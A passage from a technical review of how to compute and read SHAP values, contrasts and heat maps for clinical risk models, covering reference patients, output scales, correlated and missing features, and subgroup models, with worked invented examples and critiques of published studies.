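Chen, Lundberg and Lee also give a real example, a neural network that uses data from a US national health survey to predict death within 15 years. They explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man using two comparison groups. When they compared him with 1,000 people drawn at random from the survey, his age and sex contributed heavily, because many of those people were younger or female. When they compared him with 1,000 men over 60, his sex no longer contributed and his age contributed less. His physical activity contributed much more, because older men are less active than the population as a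 whole.

One paper recommends grouping reference patients by age and sex, which patients can't change. In its test, a reference matched on age and sex did better at identifying the features that mattered for older men. However, the test hid features by replacing them with their average values for older men, which favoured the matched reference.

*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) assumes that people who ask for an explanation have some alternative outcome in mind. The reference should represent that alternative:

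| Clinical question | Suitable reference |
|---|---|
| Why is her risk higher than usual for this operation? | A sample of patients who had the same operation |
| What stands out for someone like her? | Patients of similar age and the same sex |
| Why has her risk risen since yesterday? | Her own record from yesterday |
| Why did the system flag her? | Similar patients just below the alert threshold |

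Matching the patient to a reference group of people over 75 hides the effect of age, which may account for a large part of her risk, so the display should also show the starting risk (10% instead of 5% in the invented case). If the reference patients resemble her in nearly everything, little is left to explain. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) found that a reference distribution centred on the case itself gave nonzero contributions only for strongly curved functions.

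The opposite mistake is to accept whatever "average patient" the data contain. In the heart disease example of Padmanabhan and colleagues, the average predicted risk was about 53%, far above the average for the general public. Resampling can cause the same problem. It made deaths about ten times as common in the Singapore training sets as in the hospital, so an analyst who took reference patients from those sets would be comparing each new patient with an unusually sick group.

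Sarpong and Commey argue that SHAP values correctly depend on the reference, and that this dependence becomes a failure only when researchers leave the reference unstated or present their result as the only possible one.

### Log-odds, percentage points and alerts

Doubling the odds always adds 0.69 to the log-odds, but it raises one patient's risk from 2% to 3.9% and another's from 40% to 57%. A chart in log-odds gives both patients a bar of the same length, whereas a chart in percentage points makes the first patient's bar look trivial, although her risk has almost doubled.

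The scale can also change how features compare with each other. In log-odds, the invented patient's SHAP values are 0.72 for diabetes, 1.12 for kidney disease and 0.70 for age, so diabetes and age are nearly level. In percentage points, diabetes is ahead of age by 1.5 points. A common shortcut is to calculate in log-odds and then multiply the results by a single number so that they add up to the gap in risk, here 35 points. This gives 9.9, 15.4 and 9.6 points, which differ from the SHAP values calculated directly in percentage points. When Chen, Lundberg and Lee rescaled the log-odds contributions of a tree model into probabilities, the order of the most important features changed.

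Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, measured how often the scale matters. They simulated a million cases for each of several logistic regressions with two independent features, and explained each prediction in log-odds, as a probability and as a yes-or-no decision. With features of moderate influence:

| Scales compared | A feature's contribution changes sign | The top feature changes |
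|---|---|---|
| Log-odds and probability | 6–11% of cases | 4–6% |
| Log-odds and yes-or-no decision | 22–24% | 7–11% |

Because of how the averaging works, a feature can have a positive contribution in log-odds and a negative one in probability, even though log-odds and probability always rise and fall together. A patient with average creatinine gets a contribution of 0 in log-odds. In percentage points, the starting risk is an average over many patients, and when the outcome is rare, a few very sick patients raise that average. Fixing creatinine at its average value removes some of this increase, so the contribution becomes slightly negative. The effect is largest for values near the average, where contributions are small anyway. In the simulations, it nearly disappeared when the features had little influence on the log-odds. The simulated rates are not estimates for hospital models.

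Kumar and Chandran advise explaining whichever output people act on. By that rule, a hospital that acts only on alerts should explain the alert. But contributions to a yes-or-no output change abruptly at the threshold, so two nearly identical patients on either side of it can receive quite different explanations. Contributions in percentage points, shown next to the predicted risk and the threshold, are probably easier to use at the bedside. Contributions in log-odds suit developers who want to check the model's terms.

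Even differences given as percentages need to be labeled as relative or in percentage points. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe the patient whose predicted risk was 19 percentage points below the average of 53% as having a risk about 36% lower. Both figures are right, because 19 is about 36% of 53, but a reader who takes the 36% for percentage points will think the difference is nearly twice as large as it is.

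### Features that carry the same information

Suppose a model uses both a diabetes code and an insulin prescription. Either one raises the predicted risk from 5% to 15%, and having both raises it no further. SHAP credits 10 percentage points to whichever feature is added first and none to the other, so each averages 5. If the developers had left out the prescription, the code would have received all 10. Diabetes looks half as important because two features represent it, and it would rank below a condition worth 7 points.

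Contrasts mislead even more here. Switching off the diabetes code leaves the risk at 15% because the prescription is still there, and switching off the prescription alone also changes nothing. The 10-point effect appears only when both are switched off, so a list of single contrasts would suggest that diabetes has no effect on this patient's prediction.

A further problem arises when SHAP compares the patient with a population, because it has to fill in values for the features that are "absent" from a combination. For example, a simpler model might use only the insulin prescription and predict 15% with it and 5% without. In the hospital, 20% of patients have a diabetes code, half of those take insulin, and nobody else does, so the average prediction is 6%. For a patient with both the code and the prescription, the prediction is 15%, which leaves SHAP 9 percentage points to divide between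 the two features.

One approach, called marginal or interventional SHAP, breaks the correlation by drawing the insulin value from all patients, whether or not they have diabetes, when insulin is absent. Knowing the code then leaves the average at 6%, so the code gets 0 and insulin gets 9.

The alternative, called conditional or observational SHAP, keeps the correlation by drawing the insulin value only from patients who also have the diabetes code. Half of them take insulin, so knowing the code raises the expected prediction to 10%. The code adds 4 points if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so it is credited with the average, 2 points, even though the model never uses it. Insulin is credited with the other 7.

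Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same thing in survey data on 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI), to predict death within five years. BMI got no credit when they broke the correlations between features. When they kept the correlations and included BMI in the explanation, BMI got credit and the contributions of the other features shrank.

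They argue that whether to keep or break correlations between features depends on the purpose. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set the top ones to the average. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking that broke correlations. This is expected, since the other ranking can include features the model ignores, and changing those does not affect the prediction. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The ranking that kept correlations found more of the 40, because the model used some genes but not others that carried similar information.

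Breaking correlations is the better default for a clinician who asks what the model used. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that it also helps with debugging, because it can show whether a model depends on BMI or on weight. Sarpong and Commey recommend breaking correlations for tree models on tabular data. Keeping correlations is more useful to a researcher looking for markers of disease, or to an auditor who suspects that a model uses other features to reconstruct one that was deliberately excluded, such as ethnicity.

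*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a drawback of each approach. Breaking correlations creates patients who could hardly exist, such as one whose record lists insulin but not diabetes. In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024), a plot of just two correlated features shows many of the artificial cases well outside the training data. Using reference patients of similar age and sex may reduce this problem, because swapping values between similar people produces fewer impossible combinations. Keeping correlations requires a second model of how all the features relate, and errors in that model pass into the explanation.

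### Missing values and tests that nobody ordered

Some features are missing because nobody measured them. When software fills in a missing value, as it did for the diabetes entries in Singapore, the explanation treats the filled-in value as a measurement. If the software fills in the median haemoglobin and the reference is also the median, haemoglobin contributes 0. The display then looks the same as it would for a patient whose measured haemoglobin was typical, even though this patient could be severely anaemic.

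*Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of filling in missing values, from simple averages to methods that predict each missing value from the patient's other features. The choice of method changed the SHAP values. The method that gave the most accurate predictions did not always give the most accurate SHAP values, so a hospital that chooses a method on predictive performance alone may get less accurate explanations. XGBoost can handle missing values directly, but this could seriously distort the explanations compared with filling in the values before training.

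The problem is worse when data come from several hospitals and some never record certain features. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) found that filling such gaps before calculating SHAP values produced a systematic bias, with a mean squared error up to 3.1 times that of methods that don't fill them. The bias appeared with every standard filling method tested. A practical safeguard is to fill each gap several times with different plausible values and show how much the features' contributions change.

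Missing values are also informative, because doctors order tests when they are worried. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and found that those with life-threatening disease had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients. *Prediction of 90-day mortality in older patients after discharge* gave its model the decision to order blood tests instead of the results, because emergency staff usually order the tests within minutes but the results take at least an hour. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* notes that patients are tested more often as their disease becomes more severe, and that the pattern of missing tests may carry clinical information.

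A contribution labelled "lactate" can combine the effect of the test result with the effect of a clinician's decision to order the test. Suppose a model predicts a 2% risk when nobody has ordered a lactate test, 6% when the result is normal and 15% when it is high. For a patient with a high result, lactate contributes 13 percentage points compared with an untested patient, but only 9 compared with a patient whose result was normal. The other 4 points come from the decision to order the test, which is of little use to the doctor reading the explanation, particularly if that doctor ordered it. Developers can separate the two effects by giving the model an extra feature for whether the test took place, or by using only tested patients as the reference.

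### Grouping features before reporting them

Patient records contain many overlapping entries, so a list of single features can spread one clinical fact over many lines. The 265 yes-or-no features for words in the Singapore operation descriptions are an extreme case, and a surgeon would rather see one contribution for the type of operation. Because SHAP values add up, the simplest solution is to sum the values of related features. The diabetes code and the insulin prescription then give 5 + 5 = 10 points, the full effect of the information they share.

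Analysts can also treat the group as a single feature from the start, adding or leaving out all its members together. The result can differ from the sum of the separate values. For the invented patient, the separate SHAP values for diabetes and kidney disease sum to 25.8 points, leaving 9.2 for age. If the two conditions enter as one feature, their value is 25 points and the value for age is 10. This happens because SHAP splits each joint effect equally among the features involved, and grouping reduces their number. Both methods are legitimate, and the difference between them usually matters less than the choice of groups.

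*CardioMeta* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) groups features by type. Its model identifies people who have diabetes, high blood pressure or cardiovascular disease, and the paper reports contributions for seven groups: demographic, body measurements, vital signs, laboratory, lifestyle, medication and history, and diet. This shows which parts of the record the model relies on. The same grouping would not show how much diabetes contributes to a surgical risk score, because HbA1c, a blood marker of average glucose over recent months, would be in the laboratory group and insulin in the medication group. Measuring that contribution requires a single group containing the diagnosis code, HbA1c, glucose and diabetes drugs.

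These entries overlap heavily. Hossain and colleagues used HbA1c, glucose, diabetes drugs and insulin to decide who counted as having diabetes, so they removed these features from the inputs when predicting it. They likewise removed the features that defined the other two diseases when predicting those. Putting such features back raised the average AUROC from 0.839 to 0.899.

Some features belong in more than one group. A beta blocker can treat both heart failure and high blood pressure, and counting it in full under each would make the total too large. Chen, Lundberg and Lee had the same problem with genes that belong to several biological pathways, and scaled down the group totals to correct for it. Group totals can also hide opposing effects. If potassium adds 6 points and haemoglobin removes 6, the laboratory group shows 0 even though both tests affected the prediction. A diabetes group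 can cancel out in the same way, since a diabetes code sometimes lowers predicted risk because of how hospitals record and treat patients. A display should let the reader open a group and see its members.

How developers divide up a single feature can also change its importance ranking. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, used a model that predicts income from US census data. For one person, age was the most important feature. They kept the model fixed, sorted ages into 12 equal ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range, and age fell to fifth place. When they also retrained the model on the ranges, age moved by as many as 20 places for some people.

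They then searched for age ranges that would make age look as unimportant as possible. The resulting explanations still matched the model's original yes-or-no prediction in at least 88% of cases, so a simple consistency check might not expose the manipulation. Hospitals have less reason than lenders to hide the role of age, but a developer who tries several groupings and keeps the most plausible one can mislead people unintentionally. It is safer to agree on the ranges and groups with clinicians before anyone looks at the contributions.

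### What every explanation should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use feature contributions. It is a proposal and not yet an agreed standard, but it transfers well to patient records. For a single patient's risk score, the explanation or its documentation should state:

- the model version, the outcome, the time horizon and the predicted risk
- who the reference patients are, how many there are and their average predicted risk
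- whether contributions are in percentage points, log-odds or relative change
- whether the calculation breaks or keeps correlations between features
- which of the patient's values are missing and what the software put in their place
- whether a laboratory feature reflects the result, the decision to order the test, or both
- which features each group contains, and whether the display leaves out or cancels any contributions

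## Making and reading heat maps across many patients

A heat map can show whether a model treats some groups of patients differently from others. Contributions for a single patient can't show this, and a population ranking averages the differences away. Usually each row is a patient, each column is a feature, and the colour of a cell represents a number. Banerjee and colleagues filled the cells with contrasts to make what they called a class-contrastive heat map. Other researchers fill them with SHAP values, or use the columns for successive days in one patient's illness, so the same colour can mean different things in different heat maps.

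### From single contrasts to a grid

A class-contrastive heat map takes five steps:

1. Train the model on one part of the data, then leave it unchanged.
2. For a patient in the test set, set one yes-or-no feature to 1 and record the predicted risk.
3. Set the same feature to 0, with everything else as before, and record the risk again.
4. Subtract the second risk from the first and colour the cell, for example red for an increase and blue for a decrease.
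5. Repeat this for every feature and every test patient, then reorder the rows and columns so that similar ones are next to each other.

The second and third steps ignore the value the patient really has. The invented model of diabetes, kidney disease and age over 75 gives these contrasts, in percentage points, for four patients:

| Patient's conditions | Predicted risk | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Age over 75 |
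|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Kidney disease | 12% | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| Kidney disease, over 75 | 20% | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| All three | 40% | 20 | 25 | 15 |

The last two patients have the same value in the diabetes cell, although only one of them has diabetes. The predicted risk for the patient with all three conditions would fall by 20 points without the diabetes diagnosis, while the other patient's would rise by 20 points with it. A grid of contrasts alone doesn't show this difference, or that one patient's predicted risk is twice the other's.

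The reordering in the last step treats each row as a list of numbers. Banerjee and colleagues measured the distance between two patients by squaring the differences between their cells, adding the squares and taking the square root. In the table, the patient with kidney disease alone is closest to the one who is also over 75, at √(7² + 3² + 0²) = 7.6, so the software joins these two first. It then compares groups by their two most distant members and keeps joining the closest groups until one is left. The patient with no conditions joins next, and the patient with all three joins last. The software produces an order even from random numbers, so a solid block of colour is weak evidence that a group of patients belongs together.

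### The schizophrenia study

Banerjee and colleagues used the records of 1,706 patients with schizophrenia from the mental health service for Cambridgeshire and Peterborough in England. Their models predicted whether a patient had died at any time between first referral and the end of the study. The features were:

- age and gender
- medication, including antidepressants, diuretics and two generations of antipsychotics
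- other illnesses, including dementia, delirium, diabetes, and cardiovascular and respiratory disease
- social and personal factors, including lack of family support, alcohol or drug abuse, self-harm and earlier suicide attempts

The team trained the models on half of the patients, used a quarter to choose the settings and tested on the remaining quarter, about 427 people. They repeated this ten times with different random splits. The random forest built on the neural network (an autoencoder) had an average AUROC of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.82), compared with 0.68 for logistic regression.

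Much of that gap may come from how the team fitted the regression. *Generating Complex Explanations for Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a follow-up on the same patients, tried a penalised logistic regression, which shrinks weights that have little support in the data. The confidence interval for this model was 0.72 to 0.74, compared with 0.71 to 0.79 for a random forest that used the original features without the autoencoder. The more complex model still performed better than the simpler ones, but by less than the first comparison suggests.

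The two models in the 2021 study produce different kinds of heat map. The logistic regression had no interaction terms, so all the cells in a column must have the same sign. Their values differ in size only because the same change in log-odds moves some patients' risk further than others', so a dark patch within a column marks patients whose other features put them nearer the middle of the risk range. The map cannot show that a feature works differently for some patients, such as the small group in which diabetes appeared to lower the risk.

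A random forest can give both positive and negative cells in one column. In its heat map, antidepressants and second-generation antipsychotics lowered the predicted risk for one group of patients. For a few patients, respiratory disease or Alzheimer's disease also lowered it, which makes little medical sense. Banerjee and colleagues suspect this happens because few training patients had certain features, or because features are correlated.

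Their captions make these patches harder to interpret by describing blue areas as patients with a low predicted risk of death. A blue cell shows only that the feature lowers the patient's predicted risk. If a feature lowers that risk from 70% to 60%, its cell is blue even though the risk is still high.

The features also leave out the dates of events. A diagnosis or prescription counted if it appeared at any point in the study period, so the model received delirium in the last week of life and 20 years of diabetes in the same form. Patients who live longer also have more time to receive a prescription, which could by itself make a drug look protective.

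### Pairs, triples and numeric features

Banerjee and colleagues looked for conditions that matter in combination by setting two features to 1 together, then both to 0, and making a column for every pair. Delirium with dementia raised the predicted risk for some patients, as did dementia with cardiovascular disease. Diuretics with cardiovascular disease lowered it for others. The 2024 follow-up did the same with three features at a time.

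The number of columns grows quickly. With *M* features there are *M*(*M* − 1)/2 pairs and *M*(*M* − 1)(*M* − 2)/6 triples:

| Features | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |

The logistic regression in the schizophrenia study had 20 yes-or-no features besides age, which form 1,140 possible triples. A heat map with a column for each triple and a row for each of the 427 patients would have almost half a million cells and need nearly a million predictions. A computer can make that many predictions, but the map would have too many columns for anyone to read carefully.

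A strong colour in a pair's column doesn't prove that the two features interact, because one of them may produce the whole effect. To find the interaction, an analyst has to subtract what each feature does alone. In the invented model, diabetes and kidney disease together add 30 points for someone over 75, and 15 of those points remain after the subtraction. Banerjee and colleagues ran a related check by adding an interaction between dementia and cardiovascular disease to their logistic regression. The estimate was positive but not statistically significant, so the evidence for that interaction is weak.

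In *Generating complex explanations from machine learning models using class-contrastive reasoning*, Yang and Banerjee (2023) extended the method to numeric features. They trained a neural network to predict diabetes from eight features in the Pima data set, a standard collection of records on 768 women. For each test patient, they set a feature to its maximum and then to its minimum. Glucose had the largest effect. In the map of triples, the six columns that contain both glucose and number of pregnancies had differences mostly above 0.7, and they read this as a sign that the two features matter together. But the colour scale for single features already went up to 0.7, so glucose may account for most of these differences.

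Going from minimum to maximum has other drawbacks. One extreme patient can set the range for everybody. If both very low and very high values are dangerous, the two predictions may be similar and the cell will be almost white. The minimum may also be an error. According to *A diabetes prediction model based on Boruta feature selection and ensemble learning*, the Pima values for glucose, blood pressure and body mass index all start at 0. *An enhanced diabetes prediction amidst COVID-19 using ensemble models* counted five zeros for glucose, 35 for blood pressure and 11 for body mass index, and treated them as missing values. Yang and Banerjee do not mention replacing the zeros. If they kept them, their glucose column compares each woman at a very high glucose level with the same woman at a level of 0, which nobody could survive.

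Comparing two ordinary values, such as the 25th and 75th percentiles, would be safer. An individual conditional expectation plot gives more detail because it shows one patient's predicted risk as a curve over a feature's whole range. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) points out that each curve includes the patient's real value, so a reader can see how the model behaves as the curve moves away from real data. However, each feature needs its own plot.

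### Combinations that no patient has

The triples in the 2024 follow-up led to a false explanation. It described three patients with respiratory disease, drugs for high blood pressure and personal risk factors (a code that covers allergies and missed medication, among other things) as being at higher risk of death. A check of the records in that study found no patient in the training or test set with all three traits.

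This mistake is easy to make because the procedure switches on all three features for every test patient, so the column fills with colour whether or not anyone has the combination. The three patients were presumably those whose rows had strong colour. Such combinations are also usually rare. If three unrelated traits each occur in 5% of patients, only about one patient in 8,000 has all three, and the training set had about 853 patients.

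Switching even one feature can create an impossible record. In the schizophrenia study, a mention of aspirin counted as evidence of cardiovascular disease, and the logistic regression also had a feature for aspirin. Switching off only cardiovascular disease for a patient on aspirin produces a record that seems to contradict the study's definitions.

A model still returns a number for such a record, and Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, explain where it comes from. They simulated an outcome that depended on only one of two strongly correlated features and trained a random forest on it. The forest largely ignored the irrelevant feature where there were data, but its predictions changed with both features where there were none, because each tree's prediction came from whichever group of real cases its splits happened to reach. In a larger simulation, both random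 forests and neural networks overrated correlated features, while linear models ranked them correctly, though they were favoured because the true relationship was linear. In a clinical example from Hooker and Mentch, testing pregnancy as a feature requires predictions about pregnant men.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, find the same weakness in SHAP and propose ways to keep altered records close to real ones. One method predicts a feature from all the others and shuffles only the part the prediction doesn't explain. They prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features fit a statistical model called a Gaussian copula. That assumption is easier to defend for blood tests than for yes-or-no diagnoses. For diagnoses, a simpler precaution is to count the training patients who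 have the whole combination and those who have none of it, and leave the column grey if either number is too small.

Such a count would also have drawn attention to another explanation in the follow-up, which attributed one patient's low predicted risk to past self-harm together with both generations of antipsychotics. Eleven patients in the data had that combination, and one of them had died. With so few patients, the true death rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 41%.

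The follow-up also tried to trace a strange result back to the data. In its logistic regression, an earlier suicide attempt combined with second-generation antipsychotics appeared to lower the risk of death. After the follow-up removed all 539 surviving patients who had both and retrained the model, suicide attempts no longer looked protective. This is weak evidence about the cause, because deleting every survivor with two traits will make almost any pair of traits look dangerous. The suggested explanation, that these patients received especially good care after the attempt, remains a guess.

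### Heat maps of SHAP values

The standard SHAP software can draw a similar grid, but by default it puts patients in columns and features in rows. The documentation for SHAP's *heatmap plot* describes a line above the grid that shows each patient's prediction and bars at the side that show each feature's average importance. The line helps readers quickly see whether the model predicts high risk for a patient with many red cells.

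Each cell depends on the patient's actual feature values. For example, when the reference is a patient with no conditions, the patient in the table with kidney disease and age over 75 has SHAP values of 0 for diabetes, 8.5 for kidney disease and 6.5 for age. These add up to the 15-point difference between her prediction of 20% and the reference patient's 5%. Her contrasts, in the same order, are 20, 10 and 8 points. Someone checking whether an unrecorded diabetes diagnosis would matter needs the diabetes contrast of 20, which the SHAP heat map doesn't show.

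SHAP maps can include age and blood tests without an arbitrary choice of high and low values, but they require a choice of reference patients. They show at most ten features by default. In *Enhancing patient stratification and interpretability through class-contrastive and feature attribution techniques*, Olowu, Lawrence and Banerjee use both approaches for subtypes of Crohn's disease, with a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between genes.

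By default, SHAP orders patients by the similarity of their explanations, so two patients can appear side by side because the model gives them the same score for the same reasons. Some researchers treat the resulting clusters as types of patient, which requires more evidence than the heat map alone provides. *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records* defined its clusters on 3,016 hospital patients who had fallen and whom the model had flagged. It then assigned flagged patients from a separate test set to the same clusters and measured how many of them fell.

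*Explainable machine learning reveals threshold associations and distinct phenotypes*, a study of women with migraine, checked whether its clusters reappeared in 1,000 random resamples of the data. It also repeated the clustering within a narrow age band to see whether the groups reflected anything besides age. The schizophrenia study would benefit from this second check, because its older patients probably had both higher predicted risks and more recorded illnesses.

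### Heat maps over time

For a patient whose condition changes daily, the useful comparison may be between one day and the next. *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* (Rucks, Korlakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for people who had received blood stem cells from a donor. Each day for 100 days, the model predicts death within the next seven days, using 22 laboratory values from the previous 14 days and five other features. The team trained and tested it on 891 patients in Düsseldorf, 93 of whom died within the 100 days. Its daily predictions had an AUROC of 0.92.

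Each heat map describes one patient on one day. The rows are features, the columns are the preceding days, and a stronger colour means that a value mattered more to the prediction. Rucks and colleagues calculate the colours in two stages. The first, integrated gradients, starts from a reference record *x*′ and moves in a straight line to the patient's record *x*, adding up the effect of each value along the way:

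contribution of *xᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*xᵢ* d*t*

Here *f* is the predicted risk and *t* is the position along the line. This method came from work on images and does not account for the order of days. The second stage therefore calculates one score for how much each day matters and another for how much each feature matters, and multiplies them. The team then averages and normalises the results from five models. After this rescaling, the colours show only which cells mattered more than others, and no longer add up to the predicted risk as SHAP values do.

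One patient's risk rose sharply twice before death on day 69. On day 13, the strongest cells were for creatinine and lactate dehydrogenase, a sign of tissue damage. By day 68, these mattered less, and two liver enzymes, alkaline phosphatase and gamma-glutamyl transferase, mattered more. The first pattern fits damage to tissue and kidneys, and the second fits trouble in the liver or bile ducts. Rucks and colleagues don't offer either as a diagnosis. But a clinician might order quite different tests for the two rises, and couldn't tell this from the risk curve alone.

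Some of the cells may describe values that nobody measured. The model accepts a laboratory feature if the patient had results on at least two of the 14 days, and the software fills in the other days from the nearest results or by drawing a line between them. As many as 12 of a feature's 14 daily values can therefore be estimates. The published maps show only the last seven days, although the model uses all 14. The five models provide a confidence interval for the risk, but averaging their explanations hides any differences among them.

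Researchers can also use SHAP values to make heat maps over time. *Explainable deep-learning models to predict diaphragmatic dysfunction and cognitive stress* combines these values within sliding time windows for patients on ventilators. Wider windows give a smoother picture but make it harder to see when a patient began to get worse.

### What the colours leave out

A deep red cell may reflect a well-supported pattern or chance. In the logistic regression for schizophrenia, lack of family support appeared to raise the risk of death, but the association was not statistically significant. A second map for the random forest, made from another split of the data, showed the opposite effect for second-generation antipsychotics. More columns make chance findings more likely, because someone who scans hundreds of combinations for the brightest patches will find some by luck. The 2024 follow-up acknowledges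 that it did not correct for this.

Each row is another query to the model, so the number of rows doesn't measure the evidence for a pattern either. That evidence comes from the training data. A column can be red for all 427 test patients even when only a handful of training patients had the feature.

The schizophrenia maps omit age, although the models used it. Each cell is a prediction at the patient's real age, but a reader can't tell how much of an 80-year-old's risk comes from being 80. Age is probably one of the largest contributors to the predicted risk of death. A column comparing each patient with the same patient ten years younger would show part of its effect.

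Colour scales can also mislead. Blue marks a decrease in risk in the schizophrenia maps, but in Yang and Banerjee's map of triples the scale labels start at 0.2, so even blue cells can represent an increase. Empty cells need a colour of their own. *OmniTFT*, which presents a heat map for a model that forecasts several measurements in intensive care, states in the caption that unavailable entries are not measured zeros.

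Whatever colours it uses, a heat map can only show information that the model received. One transplant patient in the study by Rucks and colleagues died early although the predicted risk never rose above 18%. The patient's laboratory results also looked largely unremarkable to an experienced transplant physician, so there was no warning for the heat map to display.

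## Building separate models for patient subgroups

The heat maps in the schizophrenia study suggested that a feature can raise the predicted risk in one group of patients and lower it in another. Some researchers therefore train a subgroup-specific model, using only patients who share a trait, such as diabetes. They hope to predict outcomes better in that group and to get explanations that fit it more closely. But the model has fewer patients to learn from, and few studies compare it fairly with a single model for all patients.

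### Three designs

A team that suspects creatinine matters more in people with diabetes has three options. The simplest is to train one model on all patients and calculate contributions separately for those with and without diabetes. Any difference in contributions between the groups then comes from the patients, the reference used to calculate them, or interactions the model has learned. Boosted trees can learn interactions on their own, but logistic regression needs them added as explicit terms.

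Another option is to write the interaction into the model:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x* + *b*₂*D* + *b*₃*xD*

Here *x* is creatinine, and *D* is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 for anyone else. Each additional unit of creatinine adds *b*₁ to the log-odds for patients without diabetes and *b*₁ + *b*₃ for patients with it. The difference in creatinine's effect between the groups is therefore *b*₃, and standard software gives a confidence interval for it.

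The team can also train two separate models, one for patients with diabetes and one for patients without it. In ordinary logistic regression, these make exactly the same predictions as a single model that includes an interaction between diabetes and every other feature. The choice therefore depends on how many features need their own effect in people with diabetes. With 100 features, an interaction model might give separate effects to two of them and estimate the other 98 from all the patients. Separate models estimate all 100 effects twice, each time from fewer patients.

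### Choosing the subgroups

Diagnosis is the simplest basis for subgroups. Staff usually know which group a patient belongs to, and a team can define the groups before looking at any outcomes. However, a patient with diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease would belong to three groups and could receive three different predicted risks.

Clustering instead groups patients by the similarity of their records, and can find combinations that no single diagnosis describes. Zhao and Luo (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning to Subphenotype Delirium Patients from Electronic Health Records*, clustered 10,066 patients with delirium at a Boston hospital, using 51 laboratory and bedside measurements and six ratios. They chose four clusters. The largest had nearly normal results, and another consisted mostly of patients on ventilators. The smallest, with 261 patients, had high glucose and poor clotting.

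To check that the clusters were not arbitrary, Zhao and Luo ran two clustering methods and measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.75. If both methods produced clusters of similar sizes, switching methods would have moved about 15% of patients to a different cluster, giving them a different model and explanation.

Zhao and Luo's boosted-tree models had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.86 within the clusters, compared with 0.68 for a single model on all patients. This comparison doesn't show whether splitting improved predictions, because they don't report how well the single model ranked patients within each cluster. They also formed the clusters from patients with delirium, then used a classifier to assign the other patients to them, which may have made patients with and without delirium easier to tell apart.

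A decision tree produces subgroups that people can read as rules, such as "under 65, not obese, female". It also chooses the splits that most improve prediction, which clustering doesn't try to do. But a tree that searches through many possible splits will find some that improve prediction only in the training data.

### Five models for diabetic kidney disease

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable subgroup learning-based modeling framework*, used a tree to divide 11,559 patients with type 2 diabetes at the University of Kansas Medical Center. The models predicted diabetic kidney disease, which 45% of the patients developed, from 401 features. The team let the tree choose among seven established risk factors, and it used three:

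| Subgroup | Patients | Developed kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65, obese | 3,491 | 37% |
| Under 65, not obese, female | 2,023 | 43% |
| Under 65, not obese, male | 2,011 | 37% |
| 65 or over, female | 1,907 | 60% |
| 65 or over, male | 2,127 | 52% |

Liu and colleagues then trained a boosted-tree model for each subgroup. To limit the loss of data, they started each one from a model trained on all patients and trained it to correct that model's errors in the subgroup.

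The five models had an average sensitivity of 0.81, about 0.11 above the single model. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom a model flags. But precision, the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, fell from 0.735 to 0.666, and the AUROC fell from 0.814 to 0.795. The paper doesn't report specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged. The other figures allow a rough estimate of it:

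| Per 1,000 patients, 447 of whom develop the disease | Single model | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 312 | 361 |
| Cases missed | 135 | 86 |
| False alarms | 112 | 181 |
| Estimated specificity | 80% | 67% |

The five models find about 49 more cases than the single model but raise about 69 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile, since Liu and colleagues consider a missed case worse than a false alarm. But a hospital could also find more cases by lowering the single model's alert threshold. The study set the threshold separately for each model and had the tree choose splits that raised sensitivity, so the gain in sensitivity alone doesn't show that the subgroup models are better. Their lower AUROC suggests that they may be slightly worse at ranking patients, although part of that gap may arise because a model for elderly patients is scored only on how it ranks them against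 each other, not against younger patients.

Liu and colleagues also report no calibration results, and they acknowledge that all the data came from one organisation. The study therefore does not show whether the five predicted risks are accurate or whether the same subgroups would help at another hospital.

The explanations differed between the subgroups. Total bilirubin lowered the predicted risk mainly in younger women who were not obese, and calcium mattered most in older men. Liu and colleagues offer these findings as leads for research and say that the features may not be direct causes. In both elderly groups, the top feature was an automated hospital alert about a general care plan for inpatients. The alert probably reflects how the hospital treats its patients more than the condition of their kidneys.

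### Intensive care and sepsis models by disease

*E-CatBoost* (Safaei et al., 2022) predicted death in intensive care from the first 24 hours of data, using a database of more than 200,000 admissions to 208 US hospitals. It divided patients into 12 groups by diagnosis and trained a boosted-tree model for each. Age was among the three most important features in nine groups, and heart rate in seven. Platelet count was the most important feature for blood disorders, and glucose for poisoning and overdose.

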